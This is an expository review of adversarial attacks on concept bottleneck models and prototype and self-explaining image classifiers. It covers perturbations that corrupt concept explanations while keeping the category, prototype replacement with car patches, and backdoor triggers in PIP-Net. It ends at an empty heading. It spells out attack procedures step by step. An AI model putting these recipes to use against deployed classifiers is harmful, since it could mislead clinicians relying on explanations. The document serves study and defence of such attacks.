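# Adversarial perturbations of concept predictions in interpretable models, and whether the category prediction survives them

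## What are concept predictions, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two stages. The first stage, the concept recogniser, predicts concepts from an image. Concepts are properties that a person can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings or whether a knee has a bone spur. The second stage, the category predictor, uses only these predicted concepts to predict the image's category, such as the bird's species or the severity of the knee's arthritis. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image designed to make the model's output wrong. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a CBM outputs concepts as well as a category, and a perturbation can make either one wrong while the other stays correct.

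### From image to concepts to category

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its usual notation. A recogniser g maps the image x to k concept predictions, a predictor f maps those to the category, and the whole model is f(g(x)). To build one, they take an ordinary neural network, resize one of its layers to exactly k neurons, and add a term to the training objective that pulls each neuron towards a human annotation of its concept. The annotations are necessary only for training; afterwards the model works from the image alone. (The letters vary. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write f for the recogniser and g for the predictor.)

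For a photograph of a sparrow with a striped chest, the recogniser should output a score near 1 for "striped chest" and near 0 for "red wing". The usual threshold between present and absent is 0.5. The predictor then picks a species from the scores. For an X-ray of a knee with a narrowed joint but no bone spur, the recogniser grades features such as the joint space and the size of any spurs, and the predictor turns the grades into a severity score.

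Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for wing colour, beak shape and the like.
- OAI (the Osteoarthritis Initiative) supplies 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten graded concepts and a four-level severity grade as the category.
- ConceptMNIST, which Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, built from a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 12 concepts: ten of the form "is this a 4?", plus "has a curved line" and "has a straight line".

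What counts as a "correct" concept differs slightly between the datasets. For CUB, Koh and colleagues set the annotations by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs are annotated "black wings", every crow photograph gets that annotation. A sparrow photographed from behind is therefore still annotated as having a striped chest, even though its chest isn't visible. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* by picking their test photographs by hand. In OAI, each X-ray has its own annotations. In ConceptMNIST, ten of the twelve concepts identify the digit, which is also the category, so if an attack switches off "is this a 4?" while the model still outputs 4, the concept and category predictions directly contradict each other.

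CUB also splits each property into separate yes-or-no concepts, such as "has_wing_color_red" and "has_wing_color_brown" (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). This format allows an attacked recogniser to predict "no" for every wing colour. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) instead uses attributes, each of which takes one of several values.

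### What a reader does with the concepts

In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, corrects the concept by hand, and gets a new severity score from f. They estimated the benefit of such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. The severity score ranges from 0 to 3, and replacing two concepts per X-ray reduced its root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

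Real users are less thorough than simulated ones. Bogani and colleagues asked 342 people to tell two sparrow species apart and gave a quarter of them a CBM whose concepts they could edit. Those participants changed 33% of the concepts the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right, and about a third of them never changed any. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a skin-disease CBM to twelve people with expertise in dermatology, and five of them changed no concepts. Users will therefore leave most wrong concepts uncorrected. Some will also act on a concept directly. For example, a doctor may treat a bone spur whatever the overall grade.

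### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and fits f to the annotated concepts as well, so that f never meets a prediction of g until the model goes into use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on what g actually outputs, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

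category loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier whose middle neurons need not correspond to any concept. As λ grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

On CUB, the joint model (λ = 0.01) misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model and 24.0% for the independent model. A network trained without concepts misclassified 17.5%. Concept error was about 3% under all three regimes. With 112 concepts, that is between three and four wrong concepts per photograph on average, even without an adversarial perturbation.

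Joint training gains accuracy by letting the category influence how the concepts are learned, but this influence can be too strong. When Koh and colleagues cut λ from 1 to 0.01 on the knee X-rays, feeding f the true concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the neurons no longer quite matched their labels. Sinha and colleagues found that jointly trained concepts are also easier to attack than sequentially trained ones. They attribute this to spurious correlations between concepts and category, which is plausible, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. Their joint CUB model also predicted concepts less accurately than the original. With λ set to 0.001, its concept error was 13%, compared with 3% for Koh and colleagues. Their sequential model, which has no λ, had an error of 7%, so λ cannot explain the whole difference.

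Sequential and joint training do accustom f to the ordinary errors of g. Neither exposes it to the errors that an attacker would produce.

### How large is a small change?

The perturbation δ is a list with one number for each pixel value, so the attacked image is x + δ. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fix the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. This set usually contains every δ whose norm, a measure of its length, is no more than a perturbation budget ε. The infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The 2-norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

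Suppose an image has four pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Moving every pixel by 0.03 gives an infinity norm of 0.03 and a 2-norm of √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Moving only one pixel by 0.06 makes both norms 0.06. The gap between the norms is much larger in a full-size picture. Koh and colleagues fed CUB photographs to the network at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 268,203 values. Shifting each value by 0.03 gives a 2-norm of about 15.5, while the infinity norm is still 0.03.

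A budget is hard to interpret without its norm and pixel scale. Sinha and colleagues cap the infinity norm at 0.2 for CUB, 30 for ConceptMNIST and 10 for OAI. The last two figures can't be on a scale from 0 to 1, because no pixel on that scale can change by more than 1. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a 2-norm budget of 0.3 to the latent code of an image generator, the list of numbers from which it produces the picture, so their budget has no direct equivalent in pixels.

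### Projected gradient descent

Researchers usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute how the output responds to every pixel. Chen and Zhao assume this, along with a limit on the perturbation's norm and an untargeted goal, which counts any wrong value as a success. White-box access is a pessimistic assumption, because an attacker without it has to craft the perturbation on a similar network and hope that it carries over, which makes the attack weaker. The network that Mądry and colleagues hardened on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 64% accuracy against such transfer attacks and 46% against white-box ones.

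With white-box access the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against concepts it runs like this:

1. Choose the concepts to spoil, and a loss that grows as their predictions get worse.
2. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss.
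4. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Project: if the image has left the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted point.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop after a set number of rounds.

For the infinity norm, the update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that requires less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

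In the four-pixel example, suppose the recogniser's raw score for "bone spur" is 10x₁ − 10x₂ + 10x₃ − 8x₄, and the concept counts as present when the score is above zero. With every pixel at 0.5, the score is 1, which the usual logistic function converts to a probability of 73%. To remove the concept, an attacker must darken pixels 1 and 3 and brighten pixels 2 and 4. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, each round lowers the score by 0.38, so it falls to 0.62, then 0.24, then −0.14. The probability is now 47%, and the concept no longer counts as present. A fourth round would move each pixel 0.04 from its starting value, so the projection would bring that distance back to 0.03. If the budget were 0.03 in the 2-norm instead, the attacker could lower the score only to 0.43, and the concept would still count as present.

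With hundreds of thousands of values instead of four, much smaller shifts can add up to the same effect. Sinha and Zhang say this high dimensionality is the main reason adversarial perturbations exist.

To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjecture that no other attack based on gradients alone will do much better. This evidence comes from ordinary classifiers on small images and does not prove the conjecture. An attack's strength also depends on its settings. Sinha and colleagues' attack for removing a concept takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so a pixel can change by at most 0.1, and on CUB the attack never reaches its cap of 0.2.

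### Four possible outcomes

Once the attack has run, the concepts are right or wrong and so is the category.

| | Category right | Category wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts right** | The attack has failed. | A true description with a false label. The reader finds nothing to correct. |
| **Concepts wrong** | A true label with false reasons. Anyone who acts on the reasons goes astray. | A false label with false reasons, which may fit each other. |

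A test that measures only category accuracy will miss wrong concepts when the category is right. Sinha and colleagues, whose attacks deliberately keep the category fixed, give an example involving the knee. The perturbation raises the prediction for bone spurs on the thigh bone without changing the severity grade, and the patient may get expensive medicine or even surgery for a spur that does not exist. Bogani and colleagues also suspect that users who repeatedly see wrong concepts start to discount the model's predictions, including good ones. Their exploratory analyses are consistent with this, but they did not vary concept accuracy systematically.

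In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f receives raw concept scores, so a perturbation can change the predicted species while leaving every concept correct. It shifts many scores slightly without moving any across the line between present and absent. This couldn't happen if f received yes-or-no answers, because the same answers always give the same category. A user who checks the sparrow's concepts would find them all correct and have no reason to edit them, although re-entering a correct value might help, since an edit resets the score to a typical high or low one. Only someone who knows that the description doesn't fit the predicted species would object, and that person would have little need for the model.

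When the concept and category predictions are both wrong, the concepts can make the wrong category more convincing. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, imagines an attacker who suppresses the concepts "irregular border" and "asymmetric shape" on a malignant skin lesion, so that the model outputs "benign" with an explanation that looks clinically plausible. This is also the case that a user can repair by correcting the concepts manually. If the user sees that the sparrow's stripes are missing from the list and restores them, the model may then predict the right species.

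An experimenter needs a separate measurement at each level to tell these outcomes apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that published disagreements over whether CBMs are robust come from mixing up the two levels and the kinds of perturbation. They use a concept flip rate, the average number of concepts that change under the perturbation, and a prediction flip rate, the share of images whose category changes. Both rates measure change from the unperturbed output, whether or not that output was correct, and on CUB a few concepts are usually wrong before the perturbation. To deal with this, Sinha and colleagues attack only images whose category the model already gets right and, on CUB and ConceptMNIST, only those with more than 60% of their concepts correct.

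## How can a perturbation change the concepts and leave the category as it was?

An attacker can spoil the concepts as far as possible but stop before the category changes. Sinha and colleagues built three attacks this way and present them as the first systematic study of malicious attacks on CBMs. Two of the four authors, Sinha and Zhang, repeat the claim in their survey, listing the work as the first on perturbations of a CBM's input. Sridhar also claims the first systematic study, in a 2026 preprint that does not cite Sinha and colleagues. His attacks, however, change the concepts in order to change the category.

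Earlier attacks on explanations mostly targeted those that a separate method computes for a trained network. In a CBM, the predicted category depends on the predicted concepts, so it is less obvious that the concepts can change while the category stays the same.

### The constrained problem and the weighted sum

In the notation of the previous section, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the difference between the concepts predicted for x and those predicted for x + δ, subject to three conditions:

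- f(g(x + δ)) gives the same category as f(g(x)).
- No pixel changes by more than the budget, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
- Every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.

The difference is a count of concepts that cross the threshold between present and absent. Gradient methods cannot climb such a count directly, because it stays flat until a score crosses the line. Sinha and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a weighted sum of scores:

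L = α × (score of the original category) + β × (concept term).

The concept term is the negative of a concept's score when the attack removes that concept, and the sum of the concepts' scores when it adds absent ones. The knee model outputs a severity number instead of a score for each category, so the category term for that model penalises any change from the original number.

In an invented example, a model gives a knee X-ray a raw score of 0.9 for "bone spur", where any score above zero counts as present. Its predicted grade leads the second-highest-scoring grade by 1.0. Darkening patch A of the image by one step lowers the spur score by 0.30 and the lead by 0.20. Brightening patch B by one step makes the joint look narrower, which raises the spur score by 0.05 and the lead by 0.25. Darkening B by one step does the reverse.

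An attacker who cares only about removing the spur darkens both patches. After three steps the spur score is −0.15, so the model no longer predicts a spur, but the lead has fallen to −0.35 and the grade has changed too. When α and β are both 1, the attacker still darkens patch A, because this gains 0.30 on the concept and loses only 0.20 on the category. But the attacker now brightens patch B, which gains 0.25 on the category and loses 0.05 on the concept. After four steps, one more than before, the spur score is −0.10 and the lead has grown to 1.2, so the grade is unchanged.

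Patch B works through another concept, the joint space, as it must in a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The category predictor f receives only concept scores, so to keep the category unchanged, an attacker must either perturb concepts that have little weight in f or change other scores to compensate.

### One run of the attack

To erase concepts from an image, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Record the predicted category and pick one concept that the model predicts as present.
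2. Compute L and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by 0.0001 in the direction that raises L, and reset any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Stop if the largest change to any pixel has reached the budget.
5. If the concept's score is now below 0.5, count a success and start again with the next concept.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2, as long as the category is still the original one and fewer than 1,000 steps have passed.

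Unlike PGD, this loop has no projection and ends when the image reaches the edge of the budget. The category condition is both a term in L and a reason to stop. The attacks that add concepts use almost the same loop, but they target many concepts at once and run for up to 5,000 steps. They also give the concepts more weight, with a ratio of β to α of 5, compared with 1 for removing a concept.

Anyone reproducing the attack should be careful with the printed pseudocode. The erasure loop adds the target's score to L where it should subtract it, which would strengthen the concept. Both loops check the category only at the start of a round, so the last step can change it unnoticed. This matters little when steps are tiny and a run ends at the first success, but it matters more in the longer attacks, where a changed category is one of the normal ways the loop ends. The paper does not report how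 often the final image kept its category. The step settings are also puzzling, because erasure on CUB cannot reach even the default cap of 0.2 in the steps allowed, yet its success rate rises when the cap is raised.

### Erasure, introduction and confounding

Suppose the model predicts 20 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow, among them "striped chest".

**Erasure** removes a chosen concept from the model's predictions. For example, stripes disappear from the list of concepts while the predicted species stays the same. Sinha and colleagues think this is hardest to notice in datasets where images of the same category differ in their concepts, because a missing concept is not unusual there.

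**Introduction** adds concepts that were absent. The sparrow keeps its stripes and acquires a red wing and a hooked beak.

**Confounding** removes some concepts and adds others at the same time, so the model stops predicting the stripes, starts predicting the red wing, and still classifies the bird as the same sparrow. The authors consider this the most powerful of the three attacks.

The same trio, again with the category held fixed, serves as the set of attacks in *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025).

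The measure for erasure is the share of concepts that the attacker flips. The attacker targets each of the sparrow's 20 concepts in a separate run, so if 12 runs succeed, the share is 60%. Each run produces its own perturbation, so a share of 60% does not mean that one perturbed image loses 12 concepts.

For introduction, the authors measure the share of concepts retained and the share introduced, both as percentages of the original number of concepts. If 15 of the 20 original concepts survive and 5 new ones appear, the attack has retained 75% and introduced 25%. The share introduced can exceed 100%, because an image may gain more concepts than it had. For confounding, the authors use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of concepts that appear both before and after the attack by the number that appear in either list. In the example above, that is 15/25, or 0.6. Identical lists give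 1, and lists with nothing in common give 0.

The knee concepts in OAI are grades, so "present" and "absent" do not apply. The authors count a concept as flipped when its value changes by more than 2 in either direction, which they believe could change a diagnosis. They leave out the introduction attack on OAI and measure confounding by how far the concept values move.

### Results at the default budget

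Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each dataset and kept only those that met conditions on category and concept accuracy. On OAI, the concept condition was a root-mean-square error below 0.6. On ConceptMNIST, the 60% condition on concept accuracy excludes little, because each digit has only two or three of the twelve concepts. A recogniser that predicted every concept absent would still get at least 75% right.

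Besides joint and sequential models, they tested a hybrid, in which the recogniser trains alone for the first half of the epochs and the whole model trains together for the second half. The baseline in the last row is an attack on the joint model without the concept term. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Concepts flipped by erasure (ConceptMNIST / CUB / OAI) | Introduced (ConceptMNIST / CUB) | Retained during introduction (ConceptMNIST / CUB) | Jaccard similarity after confounding (ConceptMNIST / CUB) | Average change after confounding (OAI) |
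|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% / 66% / 62% | 114% / 33% | 96% / 92% | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 44% / 56% / 54% | 71% / 30% | 93% / 97% | 0.44 / 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 51% / 59% / 54% | 102% / 31% | 94% / 95% | 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Baseline | 4% / 1% / 0% | 53% / 8% | 86% / 77% | 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.21 |

Without a defence, then, an attacker can remove roughly half to two-thirds of the concepts one at a time. (Adversarial training of the recogniser lowers these rates considerably.)

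The attacks on ConceptMNIST sometimes change even the concepts that name the digit. A 7, for example, has two concepts, "is this a 7?" and "has a straight line". Concepts about lines make up only about half of those present, so an attack that erases 67% must sometimes remove the concept that names the digit. Introduction at 114% adds two or three false concepts per image. At most one of the absent concepts is about lines, so at least one of the added concepts usually names another digit. The joint model then describes a 7 as both a 7 and another digit, such as a 2, and still outputs 7.

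Confounding on CUB removes many concepts with a single perturbation. In the joint model, only 31% of the original concepts remained. Confounding added 13%, while introduction alone added 33%. Removing and adding concepts seem to compete for the same perturbation budget, although the two attacks also use different weights, which may contribute to the difference.

### Are jointly trained concepts easier to attack?

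The joint model lost more concepts to erasure than the sequential model on every dataset. Sinha and colleagues expected this because they attribute spurious correlations to joint training.

The gap between the joint and sequential models is less certain than their averages suggest. The ranges for their erasure rates overlap on CUB (66 ± 7% and 56 ± 4%) and just touch on OAI (62 ± 3% and 54 ± 5%). Only ConceptMNIST shows a clear difference (67 ± 5% and 44 ± 4%). Introduction rates also differ widely on ConceptMNIST but overlap on CUB (33 ± 5% and 30 ± 4%). The order reverses for confounding on OAI, where the sequential model's concepts moved almost twice as far on average as the joint model's, and even its least affected concept moved further (0.35 against 0.13). The authors do not comment on the reversal.

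A recogniser that is less sure of a concept should be easier to push across the threshold, so poorer concept learning may contribute to the gap on CUB, where the joint model's concept error was almost twice the sequential model's. It does not explain the gap on ConceptMNIST, which was the widest even though both models had a concept error of 3%. The gap also does not seem to depend on λ. The joint models used a λ of 0.001 on CUB and 1 on OAI, yet the erasure gaps were 10 and 8 percentage points. This comparison is only suggestive because the datasets differ in many other ways.

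Spurious correlation also has a problem as an explanation. If a concept's score also carries information about the category, lowering it should shift the category prediction too, which should make the attack harder when the category has to stay the same. One could reply that a jointly trained f uses small differences among many scores, which an attacker can restore after removing the target concept. Deciding between the accounts would require training several joint models on one dataset with different values of λ and measuring how strongly each concept score depends on the category. The hybrid model is the closest the experiments come to this test. It usually falls between the other two models, as the authors' account predicts, but it matches the sequential model for erasure on OAI and has the highest Jaccard similarity of the three on CUB. So far, the claim that joint training makes models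 more vulnerable is well supported on ConceptMNIST and uncertain elsewhere.

### The baseline attack on the category

The baseline, which the authors call the standard adversarial attack, sets β to 0 so that only the category term remains. It flipped 4%, 1% and 0% of the targeted concepts, which might suggest that an attack on the category leaves the concepts almost unchanged.

The rest of the baseline row contradicts this. In the introduction test, the baseline added 53% to the original concepts on ConceptMNIST, or about one false concept per image, and removed 23% of the original concepts on CUB. In the confounding test on CUB, its Jaccard similarity was 0.51, so only about half of the concepts predicted before or after the attack were predicted both times. The number of steps may explain part of the contrast, since erasure allows 1,000 and the other tests allow 5,000. But the two longer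 tests also disagree with each other. On CUB, the introduction test retained 77% of the concepts and added 8%, which would give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.71 rather than 0.51, yet the baseline attack should be the same in both tests because it has no concept term in either.

It is also unclear how the baseline affected the category. In Sinha and colleagues' formula, the category term has a minus sign, so maximising it weakens the original category, as an ordinary attack would. In their pseudocode, the term has a plus sign, so maximising it makes the model more confident in the original category. If the stopping rule still applied, even an ordinary attack would have ended as soon as the category changed, before it could move the concepts much further. A low flip rate would be unsurprising in any of these cases. The comparison does support the narrower claim that erasing a chosen concept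 within 1,000 steps requires a term aimed at that concept.

In other work, attacks on the category have changed concepts. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined ordinary image networks before and after attacks, such as attempts to make a network classify pictures of fire trucks as taxis. Its concepts are components that an algorithm finds in a network's internal activations, not properties that people have annotated, so the evidence is indirect. The attacks changed the components' weights, ranking and similarity to one another, and strong attacks replaced some components entirely.

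*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes the category prediction but keeps the concept predictions, and contrasts it with the attacks of Sinha and colleagues. Its attack runs PGD against the category. Whenever a step brings a concept close to flipping, the algorithm finds the pixels responsible and multiplies their changes by a number between −1 and 0, which cancels or reverses them. An attack on the category may therefore flip more or fewer concepts depending partly on its design.

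A count of flips also misses scores that move a long way without crossing the threshold. Zhang and colleagues perturbed generated bird images at random and found that the number of flipped concepts did not fully account for changes of category. The distance the CBM's concept scores moved was more consistently related to those changes. They counted flips in the image generator's concepts, not the CBM's, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, a 1% flip rate on CUB is compatible with large movements in the scores that f receives.

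### The attacker keeps the category, not the model

The category stays the same in these experiments because the attacker requires it. Sinha and colleagues start with images whose category is right, reward the perturbation for keeping it, and end the run if it changes. Their results therefore do not show that a CBM's category prediction resists attack, since an attacker with the same access and budget could drop the condition and target the category instead. The experiments do show that a correct category is no evidence of correct concepts, because an attacker may have chosen the perturbation to change the concepts and keep the category.

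The experiments also do not show whether a CBM's category prediction is more or less robust than an ordinary classifier's, because they include no classifier without concepts. Zhang and colleagues cite the work as an argument that concept bottlenecks can reduce robustness. That is fair if it means that a CBM gives the attacker an additional output to corrupt.

The condition also restricts the attacker, so an attacker who ignores the category could probably damage the concepts more than the table shows. Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, measured the effect of this restriction by running a concept attack with and without the condition. They attacked zero-shot classifiers, which can assign an image to a category they had no training images for. Such a model predicts the image's concepts and picks the category with the most similar concept profile.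 The attack maximises the squared difference between the concept predictions before and after the perturbation.

ReZSL, one of the models tested, had a mean squared concept error of 0.0160 on animals from unfamiliar categories. Ten steps of the unrestricted attack raised the error to 0.0441. When the attack had to leave the predicted category unchanged, the error reached only 0.0221, and nearly all of that increase came in the first five steps. Across three models and three datasets, the restricted attack added between 14% and 44% as much error on unfamiliar categories as the unrestricted attack did.

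These percentages may exaggerate how much keeping the category hinders the attack. The update rule of Peng and colleagues follows only the gradient of the concept difference and imposes the category as a condition on the result. It lacks a category term like that of Sinha and colleagues, which would let the attacker compensate with other concepts, as patch B did on the knee X-ray. Zero-shot models also tie the category unusually closely to the concepts, because a large enough shift in the predicted concepts makes a different category's profile the nearest match. A CBM's trained predictor may let the attacker change the concepts further without changing the category.

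## Do other kinds of interpretable model have the same weakness?

Attackers can also change the explanations of interpretable models other than CBMs while the predicted category stays the same. Researchers have done this to networks that compare an image with stored examples, to networks that weigh features they have learned themselves, and to a tool that explains ordinary networks after training. Some of these attacks change the model or the explanation tool instead of the image being classified.

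| Design | Explanation | What the attacker changes | Does the category change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Similarity to stored training examples | The classified image | No, in the images evaluated |
| Prototype network | Similarity to stored training examples | The stored examples | Accuracy falls by 1.5 to 6.7 points |
| Prototype network | Similarity to learned visual patterns | The model's training, and later a small patch on the image | Yes, by design |
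| Self-explaining network | Learned features and their weights | The classified image | No, because the attack penalises a change |
| Ordinary network with a concept test (TCAV) | A score for a concept's influence on a category | The images that define the concept | No, because the classifier is untouched |
| Ordinary network with extracted concepts | Recurring patterns in the network's activations | The classified image | Yes, by design |

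### Moving a prototype to the wrong place

A prototype network such as ProtoPNet stores patches of training photographs as internal codes, called prototypes. For each prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in a new photograph, and a final layer predicts the species from the similarity scores. The explanation shows the matching patches side by side, for example the new bird's head and the head of a training bird. If d is the distance between the patch's code and the prototype, the similarity is log((d + 1)/(d + c)), where c is a tiny constant. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9.

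*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) used PGD to move these matches. The attack raises a prototype's similarity to a patch the attacker chooses and lowers its similarity to the patch the network first matched. With a perturbation of at most 8/255 in the infinity norm, the network matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with higher similarity than it had given the real head.

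The attack has no category term, unlike those of Sinha and colleagues. The category stayed right partly because the researchers evaluated only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the perturbation. ProtoPNet's design also helps the attacker. The final layer receives each prototype's highest similarity but not its position, so a head prototype that matches the stomach counts as much as one that matches the head. The category prediction itself was not robust, since accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers attacked it directly with the same budget.

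They attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. The attack moved at least one of the five matches in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. This criterion is generous, because a move to any other patch could count, even from the head to the neck. Huang, Xue and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). Their stability score is the share of images in which a prototype stays on the same body part after the perturbation, averaged over all prototypes.

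Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, lowered the two success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on unperturbed photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

Hoffmann and colleagues also found a failure that requires no gradient. They trained ProtoPNets on photographs of different species, with heavy JPEG compression applied to the photographs of half the species, then tested them on uncompressed photographs. The similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures look almost the same to a person, and accuracy fell from 80–82% to 45–50%. The networks had learned to rely on compression artefacts, which the explanations did not reveal.

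### Replacing the prototypes with cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, left the photographs alone and changed the prototypes. They worked with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and gave the attacker full access to the model. The attack has three steps:

1. Run a set of car photographs through the trained bird classifier and store the internal codes of their patches.
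2. For each bird prototype, find the car patch with the most similar code and put it in the prototype's place.
3. Retrain the final layer to correct the errors that the replacement causes.

The model then classifies birds by their similarity to cars. In one example, it recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

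| ProtoViT version | Accuracy with the original prototypes | With birds of other species | With cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

When Baniecki and Biecek skipped the search in step 2 and used car photographs in the training stage that normally selects the prototypes, accuracy was between 69% and 77%. With the search, cars work almost as well as unfamiliar birds. The classifier evidently needs a suitable code, and what the source picture shows to a person matters little. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design, and that people believe the explanations because they look for resemblances and find them. The experiment directly supports the first conclusion, but the second rests on earlier research into confirmation bias, since they did not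 test the car prototypes on users.

These figures measure accuracy over the whole test set, not whether each photograph kept its category. Two models with similar accuracy can misclassify different birds.

Baniecki and Biecek also write that CBMs "cannot be fooled" by this kind of manipulation, and they recommend considering CBMs for secure applications. A CBM's neuron for "striped chest" gets its meaning from human annotations during training, and the model keeps no reference picture that an attacker could swap for one of a car. The attacks on CBMs in the previous section instead change the input, which requires only the gradient of the concept score with respect to the pixels. Baniecki and Biecek cite Sinha and colleagues for the effect of input perturbations on CBMs and distinguish that threat from the one they study.

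### Changing the category behind a steady explanation

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later adds the trigger to any image whose predicted category they want to change. Baniecki and Biecek built two backdoors into PIP-Net, another prototype network, which they had trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

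The "disguising" backdoor trains the model to assign the opposite category to an image with the trigger while keeping the explanation nearly the same. It changed the category of 75% to 91% of the images with a trigger, depending on the network and dataset. The "red herring" backdoor doesn't require a similar explanation, so the model can present new evidence for the false category. It changed the category of 78% to 97% of the images with a trigger. The trigger increased a measure of how far the explanation departs from the original by an average factor of 1.3 in the first attack and 26 in the second. The backdoors reduced accuracy on images without a trigger by at most 6.4 points.

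The disguising backdoor is the reverse of a concept attack that keeps the category. It changes the diagnosis but shows the doctor roughly the same explanation as the unattacked model would. Baniecki and Biecek expect this backdoor to be easier to discover in a CBM, because a person can compare the named concepts with the image, but they did not test this.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed self-explaining networks specifically to give stable explanations, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). Such a network calculates a score as

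f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x),

where each h is a feature that the network has learned, called a basis concept, and each θ is the weight of that feature for this image. People do not annotate the basis concepts. They interpret them by looking at training images that activate them strongly. A term in the training objective keeps the weights θ from changing much unless the basis concepts change. In the 2018 experiments, explanations without this term varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other after slight perturbations, and the term made them steadier.

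The term restricts the weights θ but not the concept values h. Suppose both weights are 1 and the two basis concepts have the values 0.9 and 0.1, so the score is 1. If a perturbation reverses the values to 0.1 and 0.9, the score and the weights do not change. The stability condition still holds, but the explanation now attributes most of the score to the second concept instead of the first.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap with handwritten digits. For an image of a 9, their attack used PGD to bring the basis concepts as close as possible to those of a 2, with a penalty if the network stopped predicting 9. With an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, the network still predicted 9 but gave an explanation close to that of a 2.

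Across the test set, Zheng and colleagues compared the perturbed images' basis concepts with those of 100 random images. A perturbed image was typically closer to the nearest image of a different digit than an unperturbed image was to its nearest neighbour of the same digit, even though the first search covered only 100 images and the second covered the whole test set. They report distributions of distances but no success rate, so their results cannot be compared with the erasure rates for CBMs.

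They also attacked PrototypeDL, which compares a digit with 15 stored prototypes of whole digits. Its weights are the same for every image, so its explanations are perfectly stable by the formal measure. In one example, an image of a 2 was 0.23 from the closest prototype of a 2. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the closest 2 was at 1.12. The network still predicted 2, which is possible because the final layer combines all 15 distances rather than choosing the nearest prototype.

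These results are highly relevant to CBMs because h corresponds to a CBM's concept recogniser. In both designs, restricting how the model uses its concepts does not protect the concepts from adversarial perturbation.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) tested a self-explaining model, XSEC, with an attack designed to change the explanation but preserve the label. Most samples kept their label, and XSEC's explanations changed less than those of LIME, a standard method for explaining trained models. The paper defines the attack's success rate as the share of samples that keep their label, so the rate does not measure whether the explanation changed. The paper measures that separately, by how similar the explanations are before and after the attack.

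### Attacking the examples that define a concept

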